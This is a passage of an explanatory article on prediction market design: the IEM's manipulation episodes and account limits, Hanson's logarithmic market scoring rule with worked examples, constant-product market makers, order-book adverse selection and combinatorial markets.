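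An invented example shows how this distorts both prices. Suppose the Democratic contract has been trading at 53 cents, and the waiting bids for the Republican one are 46, 45 and 40 cents. Someone now bids 63 cents for the Democratic contract. An arbitrageur buys bundles for $1 and sells the Democratic contracts at 63 cents and the Republican ones at 46, then 45, then 40. The last prices are now 63 and 40 cents, which normalise to a Democratic share of 61%. Arbitrage has lowered the Republican price without bringing the Democratic price back down.

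On the IEM, traders soon posted new bids and asks at more ordinary levels. But hardly anyone accepted them, so the last trade prices didn't update and inflated the published forecast. The forecasting method that uses bids and asks recovered sooner.

If the price takes two hours to recover from a push, one that comes an hour before midnight on election eve will still affect the final forecast. The movement of cash into the 1996 market came so late that the price had not recovered when the IEM recorded its election-eve forecast, though no one is known to have been trying to manipulate the price.

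### What a $500 limit does

The $500 account limit offers less protection in smaller markets. In 2000, according to the University of Iowa, traders exchanged contracts worth $210,633, so a full account equalled about 0.2% of the trading. In the 2024 vote-share market, a full account equalled about a quarter of everything traded in 499 days.

A simple model shows the effect on the price once the first disturbance has passed. In the first section's example, where each trader stakes everything on one side, the price equals the fraction of the money on that side. If traders have *W* dollars in the market at price *p*, and a newcomer puts $500 on the outcome, the new price is

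*p*′ = (*pW* + 500) / (*W* + 500).

In a market holding $2,610, as the House market did in July 2026, a price of 80 cents rises to about 83. In a market holding $100,000, it rises by only a tenth of a cent. In practice the effect would be smaller, because some traders would switch sides as the price rose.

The limit also restricts the traders who correct mistakes. At a price of *p*, someone with $500 can buy 500/*p* contracts. Someone betting against the contract can buy bundles, sell the contract and reuse the proceeds, which allows her to sell 500/(1 − *p*). At 85 cents, the buyer can buy 588 contracts and the seller can sell 3,333, so one skeptic can absorb the purchases of five manipulators who are pushing up a favorite. At 10 cents, the buyer can buy 5,000 and the seller can sell only 556, so it takes nine skeptics to offset one buyer. The economists Jan Potters and Jörgen Wit argued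 that this imbalance should make cheap contracts overpriced, but the 1999 survey of Iowa's vote-share and seat-share prices found no such tendency.

One reason may be that the $500 limit rarely binds. According to Berg and colleagues, the average investment is less than $50. The traders it does restrict are likely to be the most confident, and some of them have good information. In the House example, a trader who knew the result could have moved the price by only 3 cents, the same as a manipulator. Admitting more traders avoids this problem because it reduces each person's influence while adding to the money available to correct mistakes.

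## How does an automated market maker set prices?

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a market in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they lack that information. Sensible people won't trade with that person on an order book, so the information never reaches the price. Hanson's solution was the automated market maker now known as the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which grew out of an older method of paying a single forecaster.

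### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the probability she stated and the outcome. The rule is proper if her expected payment is highest when she states the probability she believes. Absolute error, which Erikson and Wlezien used, is not proper because it rewards exaggeration.

The logarithmic rule pays

*s* = *a* + *b* ln(*r*),

where *r* is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, and *a* and *b* are constants that the operator chooses. If she believes the chance is *p* and states *r*, her expected payment is

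*a* + *b* [*p* ln(*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)].

This rises with *r* while *r* is below *p* and falls once *r* is above it, so she does best by stating *p*.

A scoring rule works well for one person. Ten people will usually give ten different forecasts, and the operator has to pay for all of them and decide how to combine them.

### One forecast that anyone can replace

A market scoring rule keeps a single current forecast, which anyone may replace. The newcomer receives the score of her own forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced. The constant *a* cancels, which leaves her with

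*b* ln(new probability / old probability)

for whichever outcome happens. If the result is negative, she pays that amount.

Suppose *b* is $100 and the forecast opens at 50%. Alice raises it to 60%. She gains 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) = $18.23 if the event happens and loses $22.31 if it doesn't, because the probability of "no" has fallen from 50% to 40%. Bob then raises the forecast to 80%, so he gains $28.77 if the event happens and loses $69.31 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the operator pays them a total of 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = $47.00. Alice's forecast cancels out of the sum, so the total depends only on the opening and final forecasts.

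Alice cannot change the score of the forecast she replaces, so she does best by stating her real belief, provided that she trades only once or ignores how others will respond. Otherwise she may earn more by bluffing. Roughgarden (2016) gives an example in *Prediction Markets* in which Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins, and a contract pays if both show heads. Suppose the price opens at 25% and Alice has seen tails. She can make $28.77 by lowering the price almost to zero. If she raises it to 50%, Bob may conclude that she saw heads. Half the time his own coin shows heads, and he raises the price to, for example, 99%. Alice then lowers it almost to zero and makes about $460 on that trade. The bluff costs her $40.55, so she gains about $190 on average, most of it from Bob. A more suspicious Bob would not believe her. Theorists have also found conditions under which everyone does best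 by trading honestly straight away.

### From forecasts to contracts

The same rule can run a market in ordinary winner-takes-all contracts. Alice pays up front the $22.31 she might lose. If the event happens, she gets this back plus her gain, a total of $40.55 after rounding. If it doesn't, she gets nothing. In effect she has bought 40.55 contracts for $22.31, or about 55 cents each.

Let *q*ᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome *i* that traders hold, and let *C* be the money they have paid in, apart from a constant. If outcome *i* happens, traders as a group gain *q*ᵢ − *C*. For this to match the logarithmic rule, *b* ln(*p*ᵢ) must equal *q*ᵢ − *C*, as Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show. Rearranging gives *p*ᵢ = exp((*q*ᵢ − *C*)/*b*). The probabilities must sum to one, which fixes *C*:

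*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(Σⱼ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*))

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*)

The first formula is the cost function. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from *q* to *q*′ pays *C*(*q*′) − *C*(*q*). The second formula gives the current prices, which always add up to $1 because each is one term of a sum divided by the whole sum.

Alice's purchase shows the formulas at work. Before it, both quantities are zero and *C* is 100 × ln(2) = 69.31. Afterward, *q* is 40.55 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The exponentials are 1.5 and 1, so *C* is 100 × ln(2.5) = 91.63. She pays the difference of $22.31, and the new price is 1.5/2.5, or 60 cents. For any other move from *p*₀ to *p*₁ in a market with two outcomes,

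contracts needed = *b* [ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))]

cost = *b* ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)).

If Alice sold everything back at once, she would receive $22.31. The market maker has no spread in the usual sense, but even a one-contract trade moves the price slightly. At 50%, a trader pays 50.1 cents to buy one contract and receives 49.9 cents for selling one.

An LMSR could also run a three-way market like the IEM's on the House. With *b* at 100 and every contract opening at 33.3 cents, a trader who bought 207.94 "lose" contracts would pay $120.40. The price of "lose" would rise to 80 cents, and the other two would fall to 10 cents each. Buying bundles of all three contracts and selling the other two would cost her the same, so she couldn't make the mistake of choosing the more expensive route, which Oliven and Rietz found in more than a third of accepted offers on the IEM.

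### The limit on the operator's loss

The IEM cannot lose money on its contracts, but the operator of an LMSR can. The table shows the operator's position if traders push a price up from 50% with *b* at 100. Amounts are rounded to the nearest cent.

| Final price | Contracts sold | Paid by traders, and kept if the event fails | Operator's loss if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.55 | $22.31 | $18.23 |
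| 70% | 84.73 | $51.08 | $33.65 |
| 80% | 138.63 | $91.63 | $47.00 |
| 90% | 219.72 | $160.94 | $58.78 |
| 99% | 459.51 | $391.20 | $68.31 |

The operator's loss grows more slowly as the price rises, because traders then pay nearly $1 for each extra contract. If outcome *i* happens, the operator pays out *q*ᵢ and has taken in *C*(*q*) − *C*(0). Since *C*(*q*) is *b* times the logarithm of a sum that includes exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*), it is never less than *q*ᵢ. The loss therefore cannot exceed *C*(0), which is *b* ln(*n*) for *n* outcomes. With *b* at 100, the limit is $69.31 for two outcomes and $109.86 for three.

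The operator's loss doesn't depend on the number of trades. *LOPMM* (2026) gives this loss as *b* ln(closing price / opening price) for the outcome that happened. If a thousand traders pushed the price back and forth all year and it closed at 60%, the operator would lose the same $18.23 as if Alice had been the only customer. The operator makes money when the closing price of the actual outcome is below its opening price, meaning that traders made the forecast worse.

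The operator also usually loses less than the limit. If the price closes at 60% and that is the true chance, the operator loses $18.23 six times in ten and gains $22.31 the other four, for an average loss of about $2. If the price closes at 99% and that is correct, the average loss is about $64.

### Why Hanson chose the logarithm

Other proper scoring rules also produce market makers with limited losses, and some have lower maximum losses. Chen and Pennock show that a market maker whose price rises in a straight line has the smallest possible maximum loss for a given minimum depth, where depth is the number of contracts it takes to move the price by a given amount. A straight-line rule as deep as this LMSR is at 50% could lose no more than $50, compared with $69.31 for the LMSR. But a trader could push its price to $1, a forecast of certainty, by buying 200 contracts for only $150.

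*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) argues for the logarithmic rule mainly because of how it handles bets on combinations of events. Suppose a market covers the four combinations of House and Senate control, each priced at 25 cents. Alice has no view on the House, but she thinks that if the Democrats win it, they have a 60% chance of winning the Senate too. Without paying any cash, she can exchange 22.31 contracts on a Democratic House with a Republican Senate for 18.23 contracts on Democratic control of both. The prices of these contracts change to 20 and 30 cents, respectively, and the other two stay at 25. The forecast for the House stays at 50%, as it should, because she has taken no risk on it. Hanson proved that when there are three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule always has this property.

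The combined market costs no more to fund than separate two-outcome markets on the House and the Senate, because the greatest total loss is 100 × ln(4) = $138.63 in both cases. It also forecasts how the two results are linked.

### Choosing *b*

The liquidity parameter *b* sets the depth of the market and how much the market maker can lose. In the table, a buyer starts from a price of 50% in a two-outcome market. The last column uses the IEM's maximum investment.

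| *b* | Greatest loss | Price after a $10 purchase | Price after a $500 purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.93 | 81.6% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | $69.31 | 54.8% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | $693.15 | 50.5% | 69.7% |

With *b* at 10, the forecast mostly reflects the opinion of whoever traded last. With *b* at 1,000, someone who is sure the chance is 60% has to risk $223 to move the price there, and if she has only $50, the forecast stays close to where the operator set it. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and her co-authors divided the error in such forecasts into three parts: the traders' own imperfect information, a bias from the market maker, and the error that remains while prices are still moving. A larger *b* tends to increase the bias, because traders who have limited money or dislike risk stop buying or selling before the price matches their belief. A smaller *b* makes prices jump more.

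The best *b* depends on how much money traders will bring, which the operator has to guess before the market opens. Roughgarden says that finding a good value generally takes trial and error. Many LMSR markets have used play money, which may help because the operator can choose a large *b* without losing real money.

### Opening at an uneven price

An operator who already has a rough forecast can build it into the cost function. If π*ⱼ* is the opening probability of outcome *j*,

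*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(Σⱼ π*ⱼ* exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*)).

The operator can then lose at most *b* ln(1/π*ᵢ*) if outcome *i* happens. If an event opens at 20% and *b* is 100, the limit is $160.94 if the event happens and $22.31 if it doesn't. If 20% is the right probability, the probability-weighted average of these limits is about $50, compared with $69.31 when both outcomes open at 50%. Hanson therefore advised operators to open at the probabilities they believe.

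With *b* at 100, the market maker can lose up to $460.52 if an outcome that opens at 1% occurs. As Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, the limit grows without bound as the opening probability approaches zero. This matters for markets with many outcomes, such as the one Carnegie Mellon University ran with 365 contracts on the opening date of a new computer science building. If all the contracts opened at the same price, with the same *b*, the greatest loss on such a market would be $590.

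Splitting a contract has a similar cost under an LMSR, whereas the IEM can divide its "lose" contract in two at no expense. If an operator opened a three-way LMSR at 33.3 cents per contract and then split one contract into two worth 16.7 cents each, its maximum possible loss would rise from $109.86 to $179.18, because traders could make the forecast more precise.

### Letting *b* grow with the market

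Researchers have since proposed many other market makers, including one that updates its estimate by Bayes' rule and formulas for trading inside an order book. The variant closest to the LMSR addresses a problem caused by the LMSR's fixed *b*. In an LMSR, a $10 purchase at a given price moves the price by the same amount after a million dollars of trading as on the first day, even though the later price reflects far more information.

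A 3% fee may earn the operator a profit, but prices still react just as strongly to trades. Using part of the fee to raise the liquidity parameter *b* makes the market deeper but distorts the forecast. If the price is 80% and *b* rises from 100 to 110, the price falls to 77.9% even though nobody has sold anything.

*A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker* (Othman, Sandholm and colleagues, 2010) proved that no pricing formula can combine three desirable properties: the total cost doesn't depend on the order of trades, prices always sum to $1, and prices react less to a trade of the same size as the market grows. Under the first two, a bundle of one share in every outcome always costs $1, so selling 1,000 bundles adds $1,000 to the cost function whatever shares the market maker has already sold. The slopes of the cost function, which are the prices, therefore stay the same,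 and the market reacts to the next trade as if it had never sold those bundles, even though it has grown.

They gave up the requirement that prices sum to $1. Their rule keeps the LMSR cost function but replaces the constant *b* with

*b*(*q*) = α Σⱼ *q*ⱼ,

where α is a small positive number. If *Q* is the sum of all the *q*ⱼ and *S* is the sum of all the exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*), the price is

*p*ᵢ = α ln(*S*) + exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)/*S* − Σⱼ *q*ⱼ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*) / (*Q* *S*).

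The middle term is the ordinary LMSR price. The other two appear because every purchase also raises *b*.

In a two-outcome market with α at 0.05, *b* is 10 and each contract costs 53.5 cents when *q* is 100 for each. Buying ten "yes" contracts raises the "yes" price to 75.1 cents. When *q* is 1,000 for each, the contracts again cost 53.5 cents, but the same purchase raises the "yes" price to only 55.9 cents.

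A bundle costs up to 1 + α*n* ln(*n*) dollars, which is about $1.07 here, and the operator keeps the excess over $1. If traders buy equal numbers of both contracts and raise *q* from 100 to 1,000 for each, they pay $962.38 for bundles that will pay $900, so the operator makes $62.38 whichever contract wins. The operator can still lose money if trading is one-sided, but the possible loss shrinks toward zero as the opening quantities do. Readers of the forecast have to normalise the prices to get probabilities, and traders pay for the operator's protection in every purchase.

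### The constant-product rule

Blockchain exchanges made a simpler formula popular, and some prediction markets adopted it. The operator buys bundles and puts the contracts in a pool, which holds *x* "yes" contracts and *y* "no" contracts. Every trade must keep the product of the two the same:

*xy* = *k*, and the price of "yes" is *y*/(*x* + *y*).

Gnosis' *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets*, a guide from a blockchain software developer, gives the example of a $10 pool that starts with 10 "yes" and 10 "no" contracts, so their product, *k*, is 100. Alice spends $10 on "yes". The pool uses her money to create 10 more of each contract, then gives her 15 "yes" contracts. This leaves 5 "yes" and 20 "no", which keeps *k* at 100. The new price of "yes" is 20/25, or 80%. An LMSR with the same maximum loss of $10 would have given her 15.85 contracts and moved the price to 75%.

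Chen and Pennock had already described the constant-product rule, in another form, as a market maker with a logarithmic utility function. They showed that if two market makers have the same maximum loss, neither can be deeper than the other at every price. The LMSR is deeper near 50%, and the constant-product rule is deeper near 0% and 100%. The table gives the cost of moving each one's price from 50% when neither can lose more than $10.

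| Target price | LMSR | Constant product |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $10.00 | $7.32 |
| 90% | $23.22 | $20.00 |
| 95% | $33.22 | $33.59 |
| 99% | $56.44 | $89.50 |

In *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, Shabashev (2025) writes that consumer sites prefer constant-product rules partly because pushing an LMSR price toward certainty is expensive. By this comparison, however, pushing the price beyond about 95% costs more under a constant-product rule, which is a reason to prefer the LMSR. His other reasons are stronger. It is hard to choose a suitable *b* for thousands of user-created markets, and people find a pool of "yes" and "no" contracts easier to understand. Gnosis adds that other people can easily put more money into a constant-product pool after it opens, which is awkward with an LMSR.

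The operator can lose everything it puts in the pool. In Shabashev's example, it deposits 100 "yes" and 100 "no" contracts, and traders buy "yes" until the pool holds 10 "yes" and 1,000 "no" contracts, which puts the price of "yes" at about 99%. If the event happens, the pool is worth $10 and the operator has lost $90. An LMSR with a $100 loss limit would have lost $98.55 at that price.

The basic formula wastes money when a market opens away from 50%. To open at one third with $100, the operator buys 100 bundles but can put only 50 of the "no" contracts in the pool, because 50/(100 + 50) is one third. It is left holding the other 50, which amount to a bet against the event. Manifold Markets, a site where users create their own markets, instead uses

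*x*^*p* *y*^(1 − *p*) = *k*,

where *p* is the opening probability. The price of "yes" becomes *py* / (*py* + (1 − *p*)*x*), which equals *p* when the pool holds the same number of each contract, so all 200 contracts can go in. A $10 purchase of "yes" then moves the price from 33.3% to 40.0%, compared with 41.9% under the basic formula.

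## What does each design offer, and what does it cost?

The operator of an LMSR, unlike that of the IEM, can lose money, and market designers have long disagreed about whether to accept such a loss. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets, describe two influential proposals from 2014. In one, a market's creator sets the opening prices and risks a limited sum, while in the other the creator sets no prices and risks nothing.

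### What an order book offers

An order book can become very deep at no cost to the operator if enough traders post offers, as they tend to on popular questions. An LMSR needs a *b* of about 495,000 for a $10,000 purchase to move the price only from 50% to 51%, and the operator could lose $343,000.

Traders on an order book also choose their own prices and can change or cancel their orders. Feil and Nendel (2026) point out in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* that the price can therefore move even when nobody trades. If a candidate withdraws, people who had bid 40 cents for his contracts cancel their bids, and the best remaining bid may be a cent. The quotes show the new forecast within seconds. An LMSR would keep quoting 40 cents until someone sold to it.

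### Why rational people might refuse to trade

These advantages depend on people being willing to trade with each other, and there is a theoretical reason to think that sensible people won't be. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. The theorem concerns traders who dislike risk, start with the same view of the odds and have already made every trade that would benefit both sides, so nobody still needs to hedge. If each of them then learns something in private, and they have rational expectations, meaning that each draws the right conclusions from what the others do, they will never agree to another trade.

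Suppose Ann offers Ben 60 cents for a contract, and Ben's own information suggests that it is worth 55. Ann would make that offer only if she had learned something that puts the value above 60 cents, so Ben has to ask what the contract is worth given that Ann wants to buy it. Ann likewise has to ask what it is worth given that Ben is willing to sell. Averaged over all the situations in which both would trade, neither can expect to lose, or that person would refuse. But Ann's gain is Ben's loss, so their average gains add up to zero, and both must be zero. A trader who dislikes risk would therefore refuse the trade.

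Real people do trade. Hanson suggested that many are irrational or want to show off their expertise, as people do in bar bets. On the IEM, party loyalists' losses help pay the informed traders. An operator who wants a forecast on an obscure subject may not find enough such traders, and Hanson doubted that new markets could attract many more of them without taking them from existing ones.

Milgrom and Stokey asked how information gets into prices if informed people do not trade, and thought that only a model of how prices form could answer this. A 2021 blog post, *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, objects that their assumptions leave such a model with nothing to explain, because every trader can already work out the correct price. This is a good reason not to treat their theorem as a description of real traders, but the theorem still applies to an operator who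 hopes to fill an order book only with well-informed, careful people.

A subsidy solves the problem because the traders' gains no longer add up to zero. If an LMSR with *b* at 100 opens at 50% and traders correctly move the price to 90%, the operator loses an average of $36.81 to them. Ann can expect a profit without Ben expecting a loss, and she can trade even if Ben doesn't. The best argument for an automated market maker is that someone who knows something can trade on it at any hour, without waiting for a person who is willing to lose to her.

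A lone expert can post a bid of 90 cents on an order book, and anyone who sees it may learn from it. But she earns nothing unless somebody sells to her, and the people who understand why she is bidding are the least likely to sell.

### What an informed trader earns

Suppose the price in an LMSR is 80% and a trader correctly believes that the chance is 90%. With *b* at 100, she moves the price to 90% by buying

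100 × [ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.8/0.2)] = 81.09 contracts,

which cost 100 × ln(0.2/0.1) = $69.31. If the event happens, she collects $81.09 and gains $11.78. If it doesn't, she loses the $69.31. Her average gain is

0.9 × $11.78 − 0.1 × $69.31 = $3.67.

This is *b* times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For true probabilities *p* and market prices *q*, it is

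*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

which is zero when the prices are right and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.0367.

The reward for correcting a price grows faster than the error. If the true chance is 90%, a trader would earn $1.09 on average by moving the price from 85% to 90%, but $36.81 by moving it from 50% to 90%. A trader who moves it from 80% to 90% pays an average of 85.5 cents per contract, so she loses money on average if the true chance is below 85.5%.

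Even if her estimate is right, she makes only $3.67 on average for risking $69.31, which she loses one time in ten. If the event is a year away, a bank paying 5% would give her $3.47 on the same money with no risk. A larger *b* raises the reward and the stake in proportion, so it doesn't improve the rate of return.

On an order book, a trader can earn a lot or nothing from the same knowledge, depending on what offers others have posted. The table shows what she would earn under some possible sets of offers if she had $500, the most that the IEM allows.

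| Offers to sell below 90 cents | Contracts she buys | Cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 at 85 cents | 5 | $4.25 | $0.25 |
| 30 at 82 cents and 20 at 86 cents | 50 | $41.80 | $3.20 |
| 1,000 at 80.5 cents | 621 | about $500 | $59.00 |

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) relates the two cases by splitting a trader's average profit into three parts, assuming she uses a proper scoring rule to decide how much to buy. The parts are her advantage in accuracy over the market price, a bonus that grows with the gap between her forecast and that price, and a deduction for the rise in price as she buys. If she could buy all 81.09 contracts at 80 cents, she would gain $8.11, of which $3.67 is for accuracy and $4.44 is the bonus. In an LMSR, the rising price costs her $4.44, leaving only the $3.67 for accuracy. On an order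 book, the deduction depends on the posted offers and can be smaller than the bonus or large enough to eliminate the profit.

Gu and colleagues also had an AI agent trade on Kalshi, which uses an order book, for 26 days. The agent turned $200 into $360.67, but other traders filled only 236 of its 396 orders, and it paid $26.31 in fees. The profit depended heavily on a few trades. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%.

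### Why posted offers are risky

Traders who post offers face adverse selection, meaning the people who accept an offer tend to be those who know it is bad for whoever posted it. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 how this produces a gap between bid and ask prices, as Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*.

Suppose a price maker knows only that an event has an 80% chance. A fraction *m* of the people who come to trade already know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If competition leaves her with no profit on average, her ask must equal the chance of the event given that someone wants to buy:

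ask = 0.8(1 + *m*) / [0.8(1 + *m*) + 0.2(1 − *m*)].

Her bid must equal the chance given that someone wants to sell, which is the same formula with the plus and minus signs swapped.

| Traders who know the outcome | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 cents | 80.0 cents | 0 |
| 10% | 76.6 cents | 83.0 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 25% | 70.6 cents | 87.0 cents | 16.4 cents |
| 50% | 57.1 cents | 92.3 cents | 35.2 cents |

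In an order book, a market maker who has to break even would bid nothing and ask $1 if every other trader knew the outcome, and trading would stop. So an order book works worst when a few people know a great deal, though theirs is the information a forecaster most wants. Like a human market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) raises its price after each purchase, but it isn't designed to break even, and the operator covers the remaining loss.

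A trader with a waiting offer can also lose money when public news changes the contracts' value. If she offers 100 contracts at 82 cents and news then raises their value to 95, someone will buy them before she can cancel, and she loses $13 on average. If the news lowers their value, nobody accepts the offer and she gains nothing. Hanson's *Issues in Information Market Design* concludes that a trader won't bother to post an offer unless someone is likely to accept it soon. The IEM's midnight expiry limits the risk from news.

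Price makers also worry about being left with too many contracts when the event settles. According to Feil and Nendel, a price maker who has bought a lot of them will usually lower her quotes to sell some before then. The midpoint between bid and ask then falls even though her opinion of the event hasn't changed, so the midpoint becomes a worse forecast.

One partial remedy is a call market, which collects orders and matches them all at set times, so that no offer waits long, but no new price appears between those times. Taiwan's stock exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge reports that trading in small and medium-sized companies became easier and their prices more efficient, while the largest companies gained little in efficiency. If prediction markets behave similarly, a thin one would lose more from periodic trading than a busy one.

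### Paying for public news

An LMSR cannot cancel its quotes. If its price is 50% when a television network announces the result, the first person to react can push the price to 99% and make $68.31, with *b* at 100. The operator loses almost the maximum possible amount for information that everyone would have had a minute later. On an order book, the loss would fall on traders who didn't cancel their offers in time. An operator can reduce the problem by closing the market before a scheduled announcement, but much important news is unscheduled.

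Because the LMSR's *b* is fixed, a $10 purchase moves the price by the same amount whether an expert or a novice makes it, and the market can't become deeper or shallower as the operator learns who is trading. Gu and colleagues note that traders who post quotes on an order book adjust them in response to news and better-informed traders. But the LMSR keeps quoting prices in a crisis, when a price maker on an order book may decide that it is safest to post nothing.

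### Waiting and misleading

The LMSR rewards a trader for improving the price, so people with the same information have a reason to trade early. If Ann and Ben have both seen an unpublished poll, whoever trades first takes the whole reward. But traders sometimes do better by waiting or misleading others, as in the earlier two-coin bluff. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) mention both tactics in *Who Aggregates Information?* and note that some contracts may never reach the right price.

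Suppose a contract pays $1 if two coins match, and Ann sees one coin while Ben sees the other. Together they know the answer, but either coin alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%. If the price is 50 cents, neither has a reason to trade, so the price stays there under either design. If Ann hinted at what she had seen, Ben could work out the answer and collect up to $69.31 from an LMSR with *b* at 100, so each would prefer the other to hint first.

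Someone with one piece of election information can usually profit by trading on it at once. For example, a good Ohio poll for a party usually raises its chances whatever a Texas poll shows. Bluffing is also hard in a crowded market, because another trader may correct the price before the bluffer returns to profit from it.

### Pushing the price

Under an LMSR, nobody can move the price without buying or selling, so every distortion puts money at risk. Suppose *b* is 100 and the price matches the true chance of 60%. A manipulator who pushes the price to 80% pays $69.31 for 98.08 contracts that are worth $58.85 on average, so she expects to lose $10.46. Someone who notices can buy the opposite contract until the price returns to 60%, paying $28.77 for an expected profit of $10.46. The two trades leave the operator with no net gain or loss.

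A weakness at low prices is that pushing a contract up costs less than pushing it back down. Moving it from 10% to 30% costs $25.13, and reversing the move costs $109.86. The IEM's $500 limit creates the same weakness.

On an order book, the cost of pushing the price depends on the waiting offers, so it can be very high in a busy market and close to nothing in a quiet one overnight. A manipulator can also post a large bid and cancel it before anyone accepts, which costs her nothing and misleads anyone who reads the forecast from the quotes. After a push, the last traded price may also take days to show a correction, as it did on the IEM in August 2024. An LMSR always offers a trade to anyone who wants to correct the price, and that trade updates the published price immediately.

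By contrast, it takes little money at any hour to push the price in an LMSR with a small *b*, and growing public interest helps only by bringing more people who might correct the price. Little evidence directly compares the two designs on this point. The deliberate pushes on the IEM and the attacks on TradeSports took place on order books, and *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, models only an order-matching market. It warns that other designs, including automated market makers, might produce different numbers.

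### Many outcomes

When an event has several possible outcomes, each contract on an order book has its own queues, and matching orders does not make the contracts' prices consistent. On the IEM, bundles keep prices roughly in line, but only within a market. For example, the IEM's House market has a contract on Democrats winning the House, and two contracts in its joint market on Congress together cover the same outcome. If the combined price of those two differs from the price of the House contract, a trader has to hold her contracts until settlement to be sure of a profit.

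The same difficulty keeps prices on different exchanges from converging. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched more than 100,000 events across ten venues and found that prices for the same event differed by 2–4% on average. To profit from the gap, a trader buys "yes" on one exchange and "no" on the other and waits for the outcome. If the pair costs 97 cents and the event is a year away, she earns about 3%, which she might also earn at a bank.

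Separate queues also make a full set of contracts expensive. Zang and colleagues examined 16,036 Polymarket events with two to ten outcomes and found that buying every outcome cost more than $1, and that the excess rose with the number of outcomes. Their estimate implies that a set of ten costs nearly 10 cents more than a set of two, though either set pays $1. Almost all of the increase came from the gap between the ask and the midpoint on each contract. Averaged over each market's life, the midpoints added up to about $1 regardless of the number of outcomes, so the extra cost affected traders more than forecasts based on midpoints.

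An LMSR avoids this extra cost, and its single formula can also link different events. Suppose a market covers two Senate races, A and B, and gives the Democrats a 40% chance of winning both, 10% of winning only A, 10% of winning only B and 40% of winning neither. Their chance is 50% in each race. A trader with a good poll from A raises the chance there to 80%. The formula multiplies the probability of each combination in which the Democrats win A by 1.6, and of each other combination by 0.4:

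| Democrats win | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both races | 40% | 64% |
| Only A | 10% | 16% |
| Only B | 10% | 4% |
| Neither | 40% | 16% |

The Democrats' chance of winning B has risen from 50% to 68%, although nobody has traded on that race alone. On separate order books, B's price would stay at 50 cents until a trader worked out the connection and traded on it.

The most the operator can lose on such a market grows with the number of events it covers. Ten two-outcome races have 1,024 combinations of results, and with *b* at 100 the operator can lose up to $693.15, the same as on ten separate markets, one for each race.

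Computation is the harder limit, because each extra race doubles the number of combinations. Hanson wrote in 2003 that a computer could not keep track of more than about a billion combinations, which is the number produced by thirty yes-or-no questions. Computers have improved since, but the 33 races of an ordinary Senate election have 8.6 billion combinations. Hanson also noted that updating the prices is NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no known method is always fast.

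A Bayes net avoids most of this work by recording only direct connections between events. If each of the 33 races depended only on whether the national vote was good, average or bad for the Democrats, 99 probabilities would describe all the races. But real connections are more complex, and in a complex net the computer can usually only approximate the prices. Hanson warned that if the approximation had a predictable error, traders could repeatedly bet one way at the approximate price and the other way at a more exact one. The operator's loss would then have no limit.

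His alternative was to run several market makers that cover overlapping sets of events, each small enough to compute exactly. Their prices may differ, but the total loss is limited. If one prices an event at 60% and another at 80%, both with *b* at 100, a trader can buy from the first and sell to the second until both prices reach 71%, and make $4.93 whatever happens. The operator can make these trades itself and keep the profit.

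Researchers have run linked markets. Hanson's slides *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2013) describe DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2013. DAGGRE had about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month, or about three per question, which would leave most order books empty. The plan for its successor, SciCast, a market on science and technology, had the same ratio, with about 1,000 questions and 3,000 users a month.

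## What happened when researchers tested the designs against each other?

In theory, an automated market maker has its greatest advantage over an order book when there are few traders and many possible outcomes. Researchers have tested this by running laboratory experiments with small groups, simulating traders, and comparing two exchanges that listed the same contracts.

### Groups of three in the laboratory

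Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, put Caltech undergraduates in groups of three and had them forecast coin flips. In the easier game, the experimenters picked at random between a coin that landed heads 20% of the time and one that landed heads 40% of the time. Each player privately saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast another flip.

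Before anyone sees a flip, the chance of heads is 30%. If the players together see nine flips and two are heads, Bayes' rule lowers it to 27%. The researchers used these pooled probabilities as the benchmark and measured a group's error as the straight-line distance between its probabilities and the benchmark.

The harder game used three coins, which gave eight possible results. Each player saw three, five or seven flips of all three coins without knowing which coin was which, and two of the coins tended to land the same way. An order book for this game needs eight contracts.

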